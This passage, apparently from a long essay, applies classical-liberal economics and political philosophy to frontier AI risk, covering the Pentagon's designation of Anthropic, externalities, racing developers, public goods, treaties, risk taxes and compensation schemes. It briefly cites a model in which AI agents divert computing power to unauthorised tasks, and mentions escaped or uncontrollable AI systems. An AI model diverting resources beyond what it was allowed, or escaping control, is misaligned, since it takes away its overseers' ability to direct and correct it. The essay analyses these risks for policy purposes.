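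Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

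Ben Thompson took Amodei's comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the army, he wrote, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. He concluded that unless Anthropic accepted a subordinate position, it should expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. This argument, which he called "basic and brutal", is mainly a prediction about power, so a classical liberal could believe it and still think the government had no right to act that way.

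Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, makes a similar argument from the state's need for a monopoly of force. Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, and he thinks a company that insists on full control of an AI as powerful as a nuclear bomb is asking for the equivalent of a private one. He suspects the real reason the law does not already treat AI agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one in a terrible attack, though he accepts that they promise great benefits and that society tolerates dangerous cars because they are so useful.

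Other writers would regulate particular uses. In a March 2026 essay summarised in Web Directions' *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to industrialisation. Factories made modern weapons possible, but governments did not need to control all of industry to deal with weapons. Patel also warns that ambitious leaders could abuse terms as vague as "catastrophic risk". His comparison fits the Blocks' distinction between weapons and other dangerous things, but it leaves open what to do about a model that causes a disaster without anyone using it as a weapon.

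If frontier AI is like a nuclear weapon, libertarian principles do not support handing it to the government. Rothbard directed his argument mainly against states, and he wanted all of them to disarm. The Blocks likewise say that pure libertarianism makes no distinction between public and private owners of weapons. On their premises, a weapon that nobody can aim only at the guilty is no more legitimate in the hands of the state than in those of a private owner. Anyone who concludes that the state should have it and the company should not needs a separate argument for a state monopoly.

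The dispute also differed from the case of the private bomb because the department wanted to use Claude with fewer restrictions, not to take a dangerous object away from its owner. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Dean Ball agreed that private firms probably should not set military policy, and thought the department could reasonably have cancelled the contract. He objected that it had also threatened the company's other business, which he saw as an attack on private property.

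Ball's objection would fail if Claude were a bomb, because the Blocks do not accept property rights as a defence for keeping a bomb in a city. But Ben Thompson's argument in Stratechery was conditional, and he wrote that current models were obviously not yet powerful enough to rival the American military. Anyone who agreed could believe that a state may confiscate a private nuclear weapon and still think Hegseth had wronged Anthropic.

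## Whether catastrophic AI risk is a negative externality

Dean Ball defended Anthropic's property rights, but he also has an economic reason for wanting the state to manage catastrophic misuse of AI. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he calls such catastrophes "massive negative externalities". This justifies intervention only if there is reason to think the market won't make developers account for the harm to other people.

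### Pigou's smoke and Coase's cattle

Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, compared what an investment earns for the investor with what it adds to the income of the whole country, after subtracting any harm to other people. Investors look only at their own earnings, so the owner of a smoky factory has little reason to reduce the smoke. He and his customers can't solve the problem by changing their contracts, because the people who suffer are not parties to them. Besides the tax now named after him, Pigou suggested subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders.

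Pigou counted damage against an investment even when someone other than the investor did it. He thought the accounts of the alcohol trade should include the cost of the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. If a loan allowed a foreign government to fight a war, he would set the losses from the war against the interest on the loan. A violent drunk and a warring government both make what Nozick would call a further wrong decision. Pigou would presumably also count the damage against a company whose AI model helped a criminal shut down hospitals.

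The economist Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that harm is reciprocal. Factory smoke hurts the neighbours, but stopping it hurts the factory owner, so somebody has to decide which harm to avoid. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops, and adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher must pay for the damage, he will keep the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If he does not have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. If bargaining is free, the rancher therefore keeps the same number of cattle under either rule, and they do the same damage, though the law determines who pays whom.

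Coase knew that bargaining usually has costs, because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke affects many people, he thought government regulation might well do better than the market. But he thought officials were fallible and open to political pressure, and that it would often be best to do nothing.

His point about reciprocity applies to some misuse of AI. If a hospital could block a cyberattack with a $50,000 software update, that might cost less than having an AI company restrict a model that millions of people use. But most people have no cheap way to protect themselves against an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody can control.

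### Eight billion neighbours

For Coase's solution to work with frontier AI, everyone in danger would have to bargain with a few companies. Suppose a developer needed permission from all eight billion people on Earth, and it cost $5 to find each person, explain the risk and record an answer. The developer would spend $40 billion before it paid anyone for agreeing. Many of these people are small children, who can't consent. A single refusal would stop the project, so the last few people to sign could demand enormous sums.

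If the developer instead needed no permission and the public had to pay it to stop, each person could hope that others would pay. Those who did pay would find it hard to check whether the developer had stopped, and they might then have to pay the next company that wanted to build the same model.

The law therefore matters much more for frontier AI than for the rancher and the farmer. The public will not manage to pay developers to stop if the law lets them proceed, and developers will never get everyone's consent if the law requires it.

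### What the company stands to lose

Let *p* be the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, *D* the damage and *W* the value of the company that built it. Society expects to lose *p* × *D*. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to lose at most *p* × *W*. If the damage exceeds the company's value, other people expect to lose at least *p* × (*D* − *W*), which is a fraction 1 − *W*/*D* of the total.

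In Ball's hypothetical cyberattack, *D* is $5 trillion and *W* is $800 billion. He gives no probability, but if it is 1%, society's expected loss is $50 billion and the company's is at most $8 billion. At least $42 billion, or 84%, falls on others.

Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, saving society $25 billion in expected losses but the company only $4 billion. The company would buy it for $3 billion but not for $10 billion, even though society would still gain $15 billion at the higher price. So we should expect AI companies to spend something on safety, as they do, but less than would be best for society.

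The 84% share does not depend on the probability of catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1%, society's expected loss is $5 billion, of which the company bears $800 million and everyone else still bears 84%. A sceptic can therefore agree that most of the loss would be external and still think the whole expected loss is too small to justify a new law.

The share depends heavily on the size of the damage. A company worth $800 billion could easily pay for an incident that just passed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The loss would be external only if the company escaped paying. This could well happen, because according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For the same reasons, the company in Ball's example might expect to lose much less than $8 billion.

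Some people think the market gives AI companies stronger reasons to be careful. A reader who replied to Ball argued that a company with a reputation for safety should be able to borrow and buy insurance more cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which profit might lead both a model's provider and the firms that build products on the model to invest in safety.

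These incentives all work through the company's profits, so they can't cost it more than it is worth. They are a good reason to expect the company to guard against ordinary failures, but a much weaker reason when the possible damage is over six times the company's value.

### Developers would die too

The calculation so far counts only money. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the developers and their families, which should make them careful. But the employees of a company with 8,000 staff would account for only a millionth of the deaths.

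AI developers could also gain far more than other people from taking the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, a standard American figure. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person. Suppose the founder of an AI company values his own life a hundred times more highly, at $1 billion. Avoiding the same risk is then worth $10 million to him, but he might gladly accept it for a product that will earn him $500 million. A farmer who never uses the product faces the same risk and may get almost nothing in return.

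Competition can further weaken the founder's motive to hold back. Suppose two companies are about to finish equally dangerous systems, and each expects the other to launch. A founder who holds back still faces the danger from the other company's system and also loses the race. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe then has no effect on the decision to launch first, because the founder suffers the same loss whoever causes it.

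Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the winner takes nearly everything. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose whether to race. In that model, they can cooperate stably if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain by winning.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three labs that would all lose everything if any one of them caused a catastrophe. Each has reason to go too fast, both because it wants to beat the others and because it bears only a third of the loss that its haste imposes on the three together. In Gan's scenario, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best served the labs' own interests,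 they would take 69 months and face a risk of about 4%.

Gan fitted the model to the 18 months and the 75%, which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from evidence about real companies. The common rule takes no account of the public's losses, so the comparison is still useful for showing that labs that care only about themselves can race faster than is good even for them.

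Theoretical work also supports the idea that self-interest will restrain developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. When the risk is high enough, the firms slow down and let safety research catch up. When it is low, they race, and at intermediate levels they might do either. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress from the other. But because the firms count only their own lost profits, they may keep racing at a level of risk that outsiders would find intolerable.

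*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a simple race game, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on how great the risk was or how they felt about risk in general. The players were not risking their lives, so this is only weak evidence about how AI developers would behave.

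### Benefits that developers cannot keep

AI also benefits people who never pay its developers. Pigou thought scientific research and industrial improvements were the most important examples of benefits an investor can't keep for himself, because competition soon passes them on to the public as lower prices. Econlib calls research and development a standard example of a positive externality.

Suppose the model in Ball's example gives the public new medicines and cheaper goods worth $100 billion more than people pay for them. Others bear $42 billion in expected losses, so the company still leaves the rest of the world $58 billion better off. On these figures, the company might seem to deserve a subsidy.

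This is a good argument against banning the model, but not against making it safer. The $10 billion safety measure would still be worth $25 billion to society, and if it didn't delay the medicines, the public could have both.

Sometimes people can't have the benefits of AI without the risk. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a one-time chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones found that explosive growth is worth the risk only if each doubling of income adds nearly as much to people's well-being as the last one, or if people expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. Otherwise, people who are already comfortable would risk losing a great deal for little benefit.

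In the 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his main example, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. He finds it would be worth spending 15.8% of GDP a year, even if people care nothing about future generations. He also runs ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending does little to reduce it.

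Jones concludes that AI labs impose "huge externalities". He does not derive this from his model, which has a single representative person who both pays for safety and benefits from it. The model supports the view that safety could be worth a lot of money. The conclusion about externalities also depends on the fact that developers bear only a small part of the risk.

Faster AI development might even make other people safer. Jones cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that faster growth may get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. In Gan's model, delay helps only because safety researchers learn something in the meantime. If they learned nothing, slower development would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer. Whether a developer's haste harms the public therefore depends partly on how much safety researchers would learn in the extra time.

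### Can anyone measure the cost?

Economists of the Austrian school, whose best-known members include Hayek and Rothbard, object to adding up costs in this way. Lewin (1982), in *Pollution Externalities*, argues that the cost of a choice is the value the chooser places on what he gives up. Nobody else can observe that value or add it to another person's. Market prices can sometimes stand in for it, but clean air has no market. Officials therefore lack prices in the cases where they need them to calculate an external cost.

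The money value a person puts on something also depends on what he already has. Someone on a noisy street might pay $500 a year for quiet, but refuse $5,000 to give it up if he already had it. The problem is worse with death, because a poor man can't pay much to avoid a deadly risk but might not accept it for any sum. We could therefore call the cost to him tiny or infinite, depending on whether we measure what he would pay or what he would accept.

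Lewin also thinks it is meaningless to calculate an efficient answer for events that don't belong to a class of repeatable events, such as irreversible environmental catastrophes. An AI catastrophe would also be such an event. The expected loss from Ball's $5 trillion attack is $500 million if the chance of it is 0.01%, and $500 billion if the chance is 10%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to tell which figure is closer.

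Even with good figures, it can be hard to know what to discourage. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks. The more they divert, the more likely everyone is to suffer a loss. Each investor ignores the risk he adds for others, so in the simplest version of the model investors build too much AI.

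Pinter then gives an example with two industries, software and consumer devices. More AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The AI agents in software firms care partly about profits, so they use more of their computing power for proper work. Total diversion can therefore fall even though there is more AI. In this example, a small charge on AI in one industry makes people better off, while a charge in the other makes them worse off.

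These are strong objections to anyone who claims to know the exact external cost of a frontier model, but they don't show that there is no such cost. I don't need to know how much my neighbour values his life to know that killing him would impose a loss he didn't choose.

Lewin would still hold polluters liable. He would replace the calculation of social cost with strict liability, under which a court asks whether one person violated another's rights and caused him harm. He admits that the court would still have to estimate damages. He also quotes the economist E.J. Mishan, who said that refusing to assume harm until the evidence is in amounts to a rule of "When in doubt, continue to pollute." For pollution from a great many sources, such as car exhaust, Lewin reluctantly accepts that "public regulation seems inevitable."

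Lewin considers whether some polluters might have acquired a right to continue, such as a factory that was already making smoke when the neighbours moved in. AI developers could hardly use this defence, because nearly everyone they endanger was here before their models.

But Lewin's approach is less helpful before any harm has occurred. He suggests that a violation differs from an annoyance in that matter, light or noise physically crosses onto someone's property. By that test, as by Rothbard's, a company still training its model has done nothing wrong. An Austrian who gives up the language of externalities therefore still needs a theory of risk.

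### A label for almost anything

Volokh (2008), in *Externalities*, quotes a common definition of an externality as a direct effect on someone else's welfare outside the market. Econlib's *Externalities Handle with Great Care* argues that standard definitions are so broad that people can apply the word to almost anything. In one of its examples, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that rich old people who spend money to stay alive impose an externality on their heirs. By similar reasoning, someone who hates the idea of machines writing poetry suffers an externality whenever a machine writes a poem. If the term is used this broadly, it would limit the state no better than Harcourt thought the harm principle did.

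Pigou did not count producers' losses to competitors as a cost to society. When electric lighting took customers from gas companies, for example, he argued that the customers gained at least as much from lower prices as the companies lost. By this reasoning, an illustrator who loses clients to an image generator has not suffered an externality, because the clients gain at least as much from cheaper pictures.

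He was less strict about people's feelings. He was willing to use a wider definition of social cost that included an enthusiast's loss when a better car comes out and he may stop enjoying his own. A classical liberal who wants to exclude such losses needs a further rule, such as counting only damage to people's bodies and property. Under that rule, someone who hates machine-written poetry would have no claim, but the victims of an engineered pandemic or an attack on hospitals still would.

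## Whether protection from AI catastrophe is a public good

Besides charging or restraining developers, the state could tax everybody to fund protection, such as safety research or vaccines. The usual defence of such a tax is that this protection is a public good.

### Nobody can be left out

Protection from a worldwide catastrophe is a public good, like clean air, because nobody can shut others out of it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) compare AI safety with a stable climate in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. If researchers found a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and every developer adopted it, a shepherd in Mongolia would be safer whether or not he had helped to pay, and his safety would not make anyone else less safe.

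The lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, but many of the things people need to produce it are not. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research money and skilled staff are all scarce, and that whoever has them can keep other people from using them.

Suppose a safety programme costs $80 billion, or $10 for each of the world's eight billion people, and reduces the danger by an amount worth $100 to each of them. If everybody paid, everybody would be $90 better off. But someone who kept his $10 would shrink the programme by one part in eight billion, and so lose safety worth about a millionth of a cent. He does better by letting others pay, and if everybody reasons this way, nobody will fund the programme.

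Small countries are in much the same position. A country that received 1% of the total benefit would gain $8 billion from a programme that costs $80 billion. But a country that received a fifth of the benefit would gain $160 billion, so it should be willing to pay the whole cost even if nobody helped. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety for this selfish reason. The free-rider problem is therefore a reason to expect too little protection, but not a complete lack of it.

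### Adding up, best shots and weakest links

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) described two other possibilities. If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the traditional assumption gives a supply of 16. The supply is only 9 for a *best-shot* good, where just the largest effort counts, and 2 for a *weakest-link* good, where just the smallest does.

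Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride most on best-shot goods and least on weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. People can wait for somebody else to act when only the best effort counts, but when the worst effort counts, anyone who does less than the others reduces his own protection too.

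Safety research is largely a best-shot good. Once one team learns how to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, others can use the method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even rival countries and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety research. But a safety discovery can also make AI more powerful, as when a better understanding of how a model works might help researchers both supervise it and build a stronger one. A government that paid for such a discovery might keep it secret, leaving other countries no safer.

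Defences against AI-made pathogens combine all three types. Vaccine design is a best shot, because one good design is enough. Slowing the disease depends on how many people in total get vaccinated. Spotting the outbreak early may depend on the country with the worst laboratories, since a virus that spreads there unnoticed can soon reach everyone else. A rich country could reasonably pay for better laboratories in a poor one just to protect itself.

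Restraint by AI developers looks like a weakest-link good. If nine developers hold back and a tenth releases a system that nobody can control, the nine have protected no one. But a developer who stops holding back could win an enormous market, a motive that ordinary weakest-link goods lack, so the experiments may offer less hope here. Barrett (2007), a book on global public goods, has separate chapters on weakest links and on "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

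*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) uses a simple game to show how much depends on the size of the risk. Two players each decide whether to start an AI that improves itself. In an example with invented figures, starting is worth $100 billion to the player who does it, but each start causes $75 billion of expected damage to both players. Each player gains $25 billion by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each loses $50 billion overall. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, so the players need some way to enforce an agreement.

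Now suppose the damage is $150 billion whether one player starts or both do, as it might be with a catastrophe that can happen only once. A player who expects the other to hold back will hold back too, because starting would leave him $50 billion worse off. If he expects the other to start, he will start too, because he will suffer the damage anyway and can still gain the $100 billion. This game is called a *stag hunt*, and each player mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise suggests that AI governance may be a problem of assurance.

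More safety research might not remove the need for restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two rival firms, faster progress on safety makes it easier for the firms to restrain themselves. But the firms may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

### What classical liberals would tax people for

Hayek, Friedman and the economist James Buchanan all accepted some tax-funded public goods. Buchanan distinguished a "protective state", which enforces rights, from a "productive state", which supplies public goods, and thought free people could agree to have both. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) quotes Hayek's view that the British classical liberals never argued for complete laissez-faire. The essay counts national defence and basic legal institutions as nearly pure public goods, and adds that governments take on tasks that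 people would find too costly to arrange by negotiation.

Friedman's contrast between the city park and Yellowstone is useful for deciding which safety research deserves tax money. Customers already pay for models that don't delete their files or invent legal cases, so a developer can charge for this kind of safety as Yellowstone charges at its entrance. Nobody can charge a Mongolian shepherd for a lower risk of catastrophe. A classical liberal could therefore support public money for tests of whether a model can help make a virus, but should be suspicious of grants for making models more "reliable", which might just subsidise the companies that sell them.

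### Nozick and the public address system

The shepherd gains from the safety programme, so it may seem fair to make him pay his $10. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed a principle that would support this, which Nozick called the *principle of fairness*. Under this principle, if people restrict their liberty in a just scheme that benefits everyone, those who share the benefits owe them the same restraint.

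Nozick replied with a story about a neighbourhood where you and 364 other adults find a public address system. The others draw up a rota for each person to spend a day broadcasting records, news and stories. You enjoy listening for 138 days, and then your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to take it, because you might prefer keeping your day to having the broadcasts.

He also objected to a version that applied only to people who gained more than they gave up. Your neighbours might still gain far more than you from the same day's work, or you might want them to adopt a different scheme. He also thought that someone who throws a book into your house may not then take your money to pay for it, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on.

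Staying alive matters more than a book or a funny story, and almost anyone would pay $10 for $100 worth of safety. But Nozick objected to forcing people to pay for benefits they had not agreed to buy, even when the benefits were worth more to them than the payment. He accepted that someone might find a better version of the principle, though he expected it to be very complicated. Until then, his minimal state can justify protection from AI only as a way of protecting rights.

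On classical-liberal grounds, a state can stop a reckless developer if the risk he creates violates other people's rights. Taxing people to pay for defences is harder to justify. *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, accepts taxes for police, courts and the military because they prevent violations of rights. But an asteroid violates nobody's rights, so the writer doubts that the state may tax people to deflect one, though he admits that this makes him uncomfortable. He would accept the tax if news of the asteroid would cause looting, because looters violate rights.

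By the same reasoning, the state could tax people to pay for a vaccine against an engineered virus, but not against an identical natural one. Officials would have to find out where the virus came from before deciding whether to fund the vaccine, which is an absurd way to handle an epidemic. An escaped AI system is easier to classify than the virus because somebody built it. If the developer had no right to take the risk, the state protects people's rights by stopping the system, even if the system has no intentions.

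The post's argument also permits violating some rights through taxation to protect other rights more, which Nozick's side constraints forbid.

Other libertarians do not see this difficulty in asteroid defence. The magazine Reason describes it as a classic public-goods problem, like national defence. An article from the Mises Institute predicts that private donors would join together to stop an asteroid, and argues that they could be trusted to do so more than the government.

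### Contracts that bind only if others sign

Anarcho-capitalists need a way to pay for public goods without taxes. One proposal is an *assurance contract*, in which each person promises to contribute only if enough others do. You might pledge $10 to the safety programme on condition that total pledges reach $80 billion, and keep your money if they don't. People then needn't fear paying for a programme that never starts, but they are still tempted to let others fund it.

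The economist Alexander Tabarrok added a bonus, paid to signers if the contract fails. Someone who expects it to fail then has a reason to sign, but someone who expects it to succeed without him still does better by staying out. To prevent this, the organiser could require everyone's signature, but among eight billion people at least one would surely refuse.

These contracts suit a few developers better than they suit the whole world. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma above are offered a contract to hold back that takes effect only if both sign. Neither can stay out and enjoy the other's restraint, so each compares losing $50 billion with losing nothing, and signs. A private arbitrator could hold a large deposit from each player and give a cheater's deposit to the other player.

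The contract does not bind a third developer who has not signed it. If he goes ahead, anarcho-capitalist principles allow force against him only if the risk he creates counts as aggression, a question Rothbard and Nozick answered very differently.

AI companies have shown some interest in mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists then urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The executives' support is much weaker than a binding contract, and the scientists were asking the state to act. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

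An anarcho-capitalist can also reply that good government is itself a public good. A voter who spends a week studying AI policy gives up the whole week but shares any benefit with the rest of the country. If people won't pay $10 towards their own safety, they may not do the work of choosing politicians who would spend the money well. This is a good reason not to assume a state will solve the problem. But the state has one advantage over the contract, since a majority can vote for a tax that everyone must pay.

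### National defence and domestic companies

Dean Ball's appeal to national defence is attractive because defence is a public good that nearly everyone except anarcho-capitalists already accepts the state may provide. If protection from AI catastrophe counts as defence, a minimal state needs no new powers to provide it.

Defence clearly includes protection against a foreign government that uses AI to attack power stations, or a terrorist group that releases a virus. The state could use taxes to monitor for new pathogens and repair insecure software in the electricity grid without restricting any AI company.

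The public-goods argument for national defence doesn't justify restricting a domestic company that intends no attack. It justifies using tax money to buy steel for the army, but not closing a steelworks. Anyone who can show that training a model wrongs or harms other people has a reason to stop it that doesn't depend on national defence.

The argument from defence is stronger when a company's carelessness helps an enemy. If a foreign government could steal a dangerous model because its developer had poor security, a classical liberal might support requiring the developer to secure it, just as the owner of an explosives depot can be required to lock the doors. A follower of Nozick would be less sure, since the harm would still depend on the thief's decision to attack.

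Blomquist and colleagues point out that treating AI safety as a matter of national security can bring it more money and attention, but may narrow the range of risks people consider and make international cooperation harder. For example, a defence ministry that looked only for threats from enemies could easily miss the risk of an accident in a friendly company's data centre.

### Developers in other countries

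A catastrophe can start anywhere, but a state limited to protecting its own residents cannot license or inspect a foreign laboratory. Nozick's principles would allow it to defend them against a foreign developer who violated their rights. That might mean sabotage or bombing, and a resulting war with a nuclear power could kill more people than the AI would have. Even so, Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

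A treaty is the obvious alternative. A government can tax its own citizens to stop them free-riding, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that no global authority can do the same to countries, and that software is hard to verify. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must offer mutual restraint and back the offer with a threat.

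The two governments have so far agreed to much less. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue to follow in November, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel may help contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige anyone to avoid causing one.

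A treaty would also restrict a country's own developers in return for other countries restricting theirs. If those developers are violating people's rights, the state should stop them anyway, so the treaty takes away nothing they were entitled to. If they aren't, the state is trading their liberty for everyone's safety, which a classical liberal might accept but Nozick could not.

The usual objection to one country showing restraint without a treaty is that this only moves the danger abroad. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown would not work, and surveys ways to check that both sides were keeping to a joint one. Developers might also move to countries with looser rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

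The objection is weaker if the risks add up. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two starts cause each player $150 billion of damage and one start causes $75 billion, so a country that holds back alone halves the damage. Cyberattacks may be like this, because each careless company makes more attacks possible. In the stag hunt, one start causes all the damage, so a country that holds back alone protects nobody. The objection is also weaker against rules that hardly slow developers down, such as better protection against theft. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national-security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows its own development.

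A follower of Nozick would hold that if training a model violates people's rights, the state may stop a domestic developer even if a foreign one immediately takes its place and nobody is any safer. On this view, a man may not play Russian roulette on his neighbour merely because somebody else would do it if he stopped. A classical liberal of Friedman's kind would want to know what the foreign developer was likely to do before agreeing to the restriction.

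## Taxing the risk or paying those exposed to it in advance

Instead of forbidding an AI model it thinks is dangerous, a state could charge the developer for the risk and let the developer decide whether the model is still worth building. The money could go to the government as a Pigouvian tax, or to the people at risk, as Nate Soares proposed in 2023.

### How a tax on catastrophe would work

In Dean Ball's example, a cyberattack does $5 trillion in damage, but the company is worth only $800 billion. If the chance of an attack is 1%, other people bear $42 billion of the expected loss. Suppose the state taxes the company that amount for releasing the model. A safety measure that halves the risk would then cut the tax by $21 billion and the company's own expected loss by $4 billion. If the measure costs $10 billion, the company will pay for it with the tax in place but not without it. This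 incentive doesn't depend on what the government does with the revenue.

The state can't measure the risk directly, so it would have to tax something it can measure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, say that a tax meant to discourage harm should fall on something that officials can check, that closely tracks the harm and that the company can still reduce. The state might tax the computing power used in training if the danger comes from training a model, but a tax on sales might be better if the danger grows with use. A taxed company can do less of the taxed activity, switch to something else or raise its prices, which also reduces use.

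Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A small model trained to design viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that makes videos. In Ball's example, a tax on computing power would be the same whether or not the company bought the safety measure, so the company would again refuse it. Testing a model also takes computing power, so the tax could make testing more expensive. Tax credits for safety work might help, but officials would have to decide what counts. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing abroad, and that a tax on all training could discourage smaller firms from adapting models to their own needs.

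Faivre and Cen think an AI tax could be worthwhile even at the wrong rate, because it would still raise money for regulators and for people whom AI has made worse off. A classical liberal should require a stronger justification, because the externality argument only supports charging a developer for the danger it creates. A tax that doesn't vary with that danger needs some other defence.

### Apocalypse insurance

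Ordinary liability insurance pays victims after an accident. When Soares suggested that AI companies should insure against destroying the world, people objected that an insurer would sell the policy very cheaply, since it would never have to pay a claim. He replied that the developer must instead pay now, to everyone it endangers, which is the third of Nozick's three ways to treat a risky act. Soares accepts that aircraft impose a tiny risk on the people below, and says a staunch libertarian might charge airlines a tiny amount for it.

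For a libertarian, Soares's proposal has an advantage over a tax because the developer pays the people whose lives are at risk. If the developer paid the Treasury instead, those people might get nothing.

Soares claims that libertarians can support this proposal without making an exception to their principles. He thinks someone who believes in free markets can object to a risk that nobody has paid them to bear, just as they can object to a punch in the face. In theory, the proposal doesn't require a state, because people could agree to refuse to trade with a company that imposes risks it can't cover, as they would with a thief. Soares's claim is sound if imposing a risk violates rights, but Rothbard would reject that premise because he wanted proof of an actual invasion.

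Soares still favours a shutdown enforced by states because he thinks the world has no way to assess and collect these payments. Governments already exist and have managed to cooperate on nuclear weapons. He turned to governments only after years of technical research had made little progress.

The shutdown and the insurance would have the same result for a company that can't pay its bill, which would have to close either way. But the insurance would let a developer keep operating if it could show that its risk was tiny, and a general shutdown would not. To defend the shutdown on libertarian grounds, Soares therefore also needs the empirical premise that no developer can yet show this. He believes it because he thinks AI companies have no idea what they are doing.

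### The price of a 0.1% risk

Economists put a price on small risks by looking at what people accept in return for taking them. Suppose 100,000 workers each take an extra $100 a year for a job with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of death. Together they receive $10 million for one expected death, so economists put the *value of a statistical life* at $10 million, though none of the workers has agreed to certain death for that sum.

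At this value, a 0.1% chance of death costs a person $10,000. A developer that imposed the risk on all 340 million Americans would owe them $3.4 trillion, more than four times what Ball's hypothetical company is worth. American agencies have moved to higher values. The Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of $13.7 million would raise the compensation to $13,700 a person, or about $4.7 trillion in total. Both totals exclude the 96% of the world's population that lives outside the United States.

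By the same arithmetic, a company could afford to impose much smaller risks. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of death costs $10 a person, or $3.4 billion for the whole country, which a large AI company might well pay. The $800 billion company would run out of money at a risk of about 1 in 4,250, so the charge works as a ban on any larger risk.

Values of life estimated from small risks may be badly wrong for large ones. If you score death at 0, your present life at 90 and life with unlimited money at 100, you should accept a probability *p* of death in exchange for unlimited money only if (1 − *p*) × 100 is at least 90. No sum would compensate you for a risk above 10%, yet the $10 million figure implies that $1 million is enough for a 10% risk. For a 0.1% risk, you would need only enough money to raise your score from 90 to about 90.1.

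One reader who replied to Soares reported preferences like these, saying they would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million but would refuse any amount if they already had $50 million.

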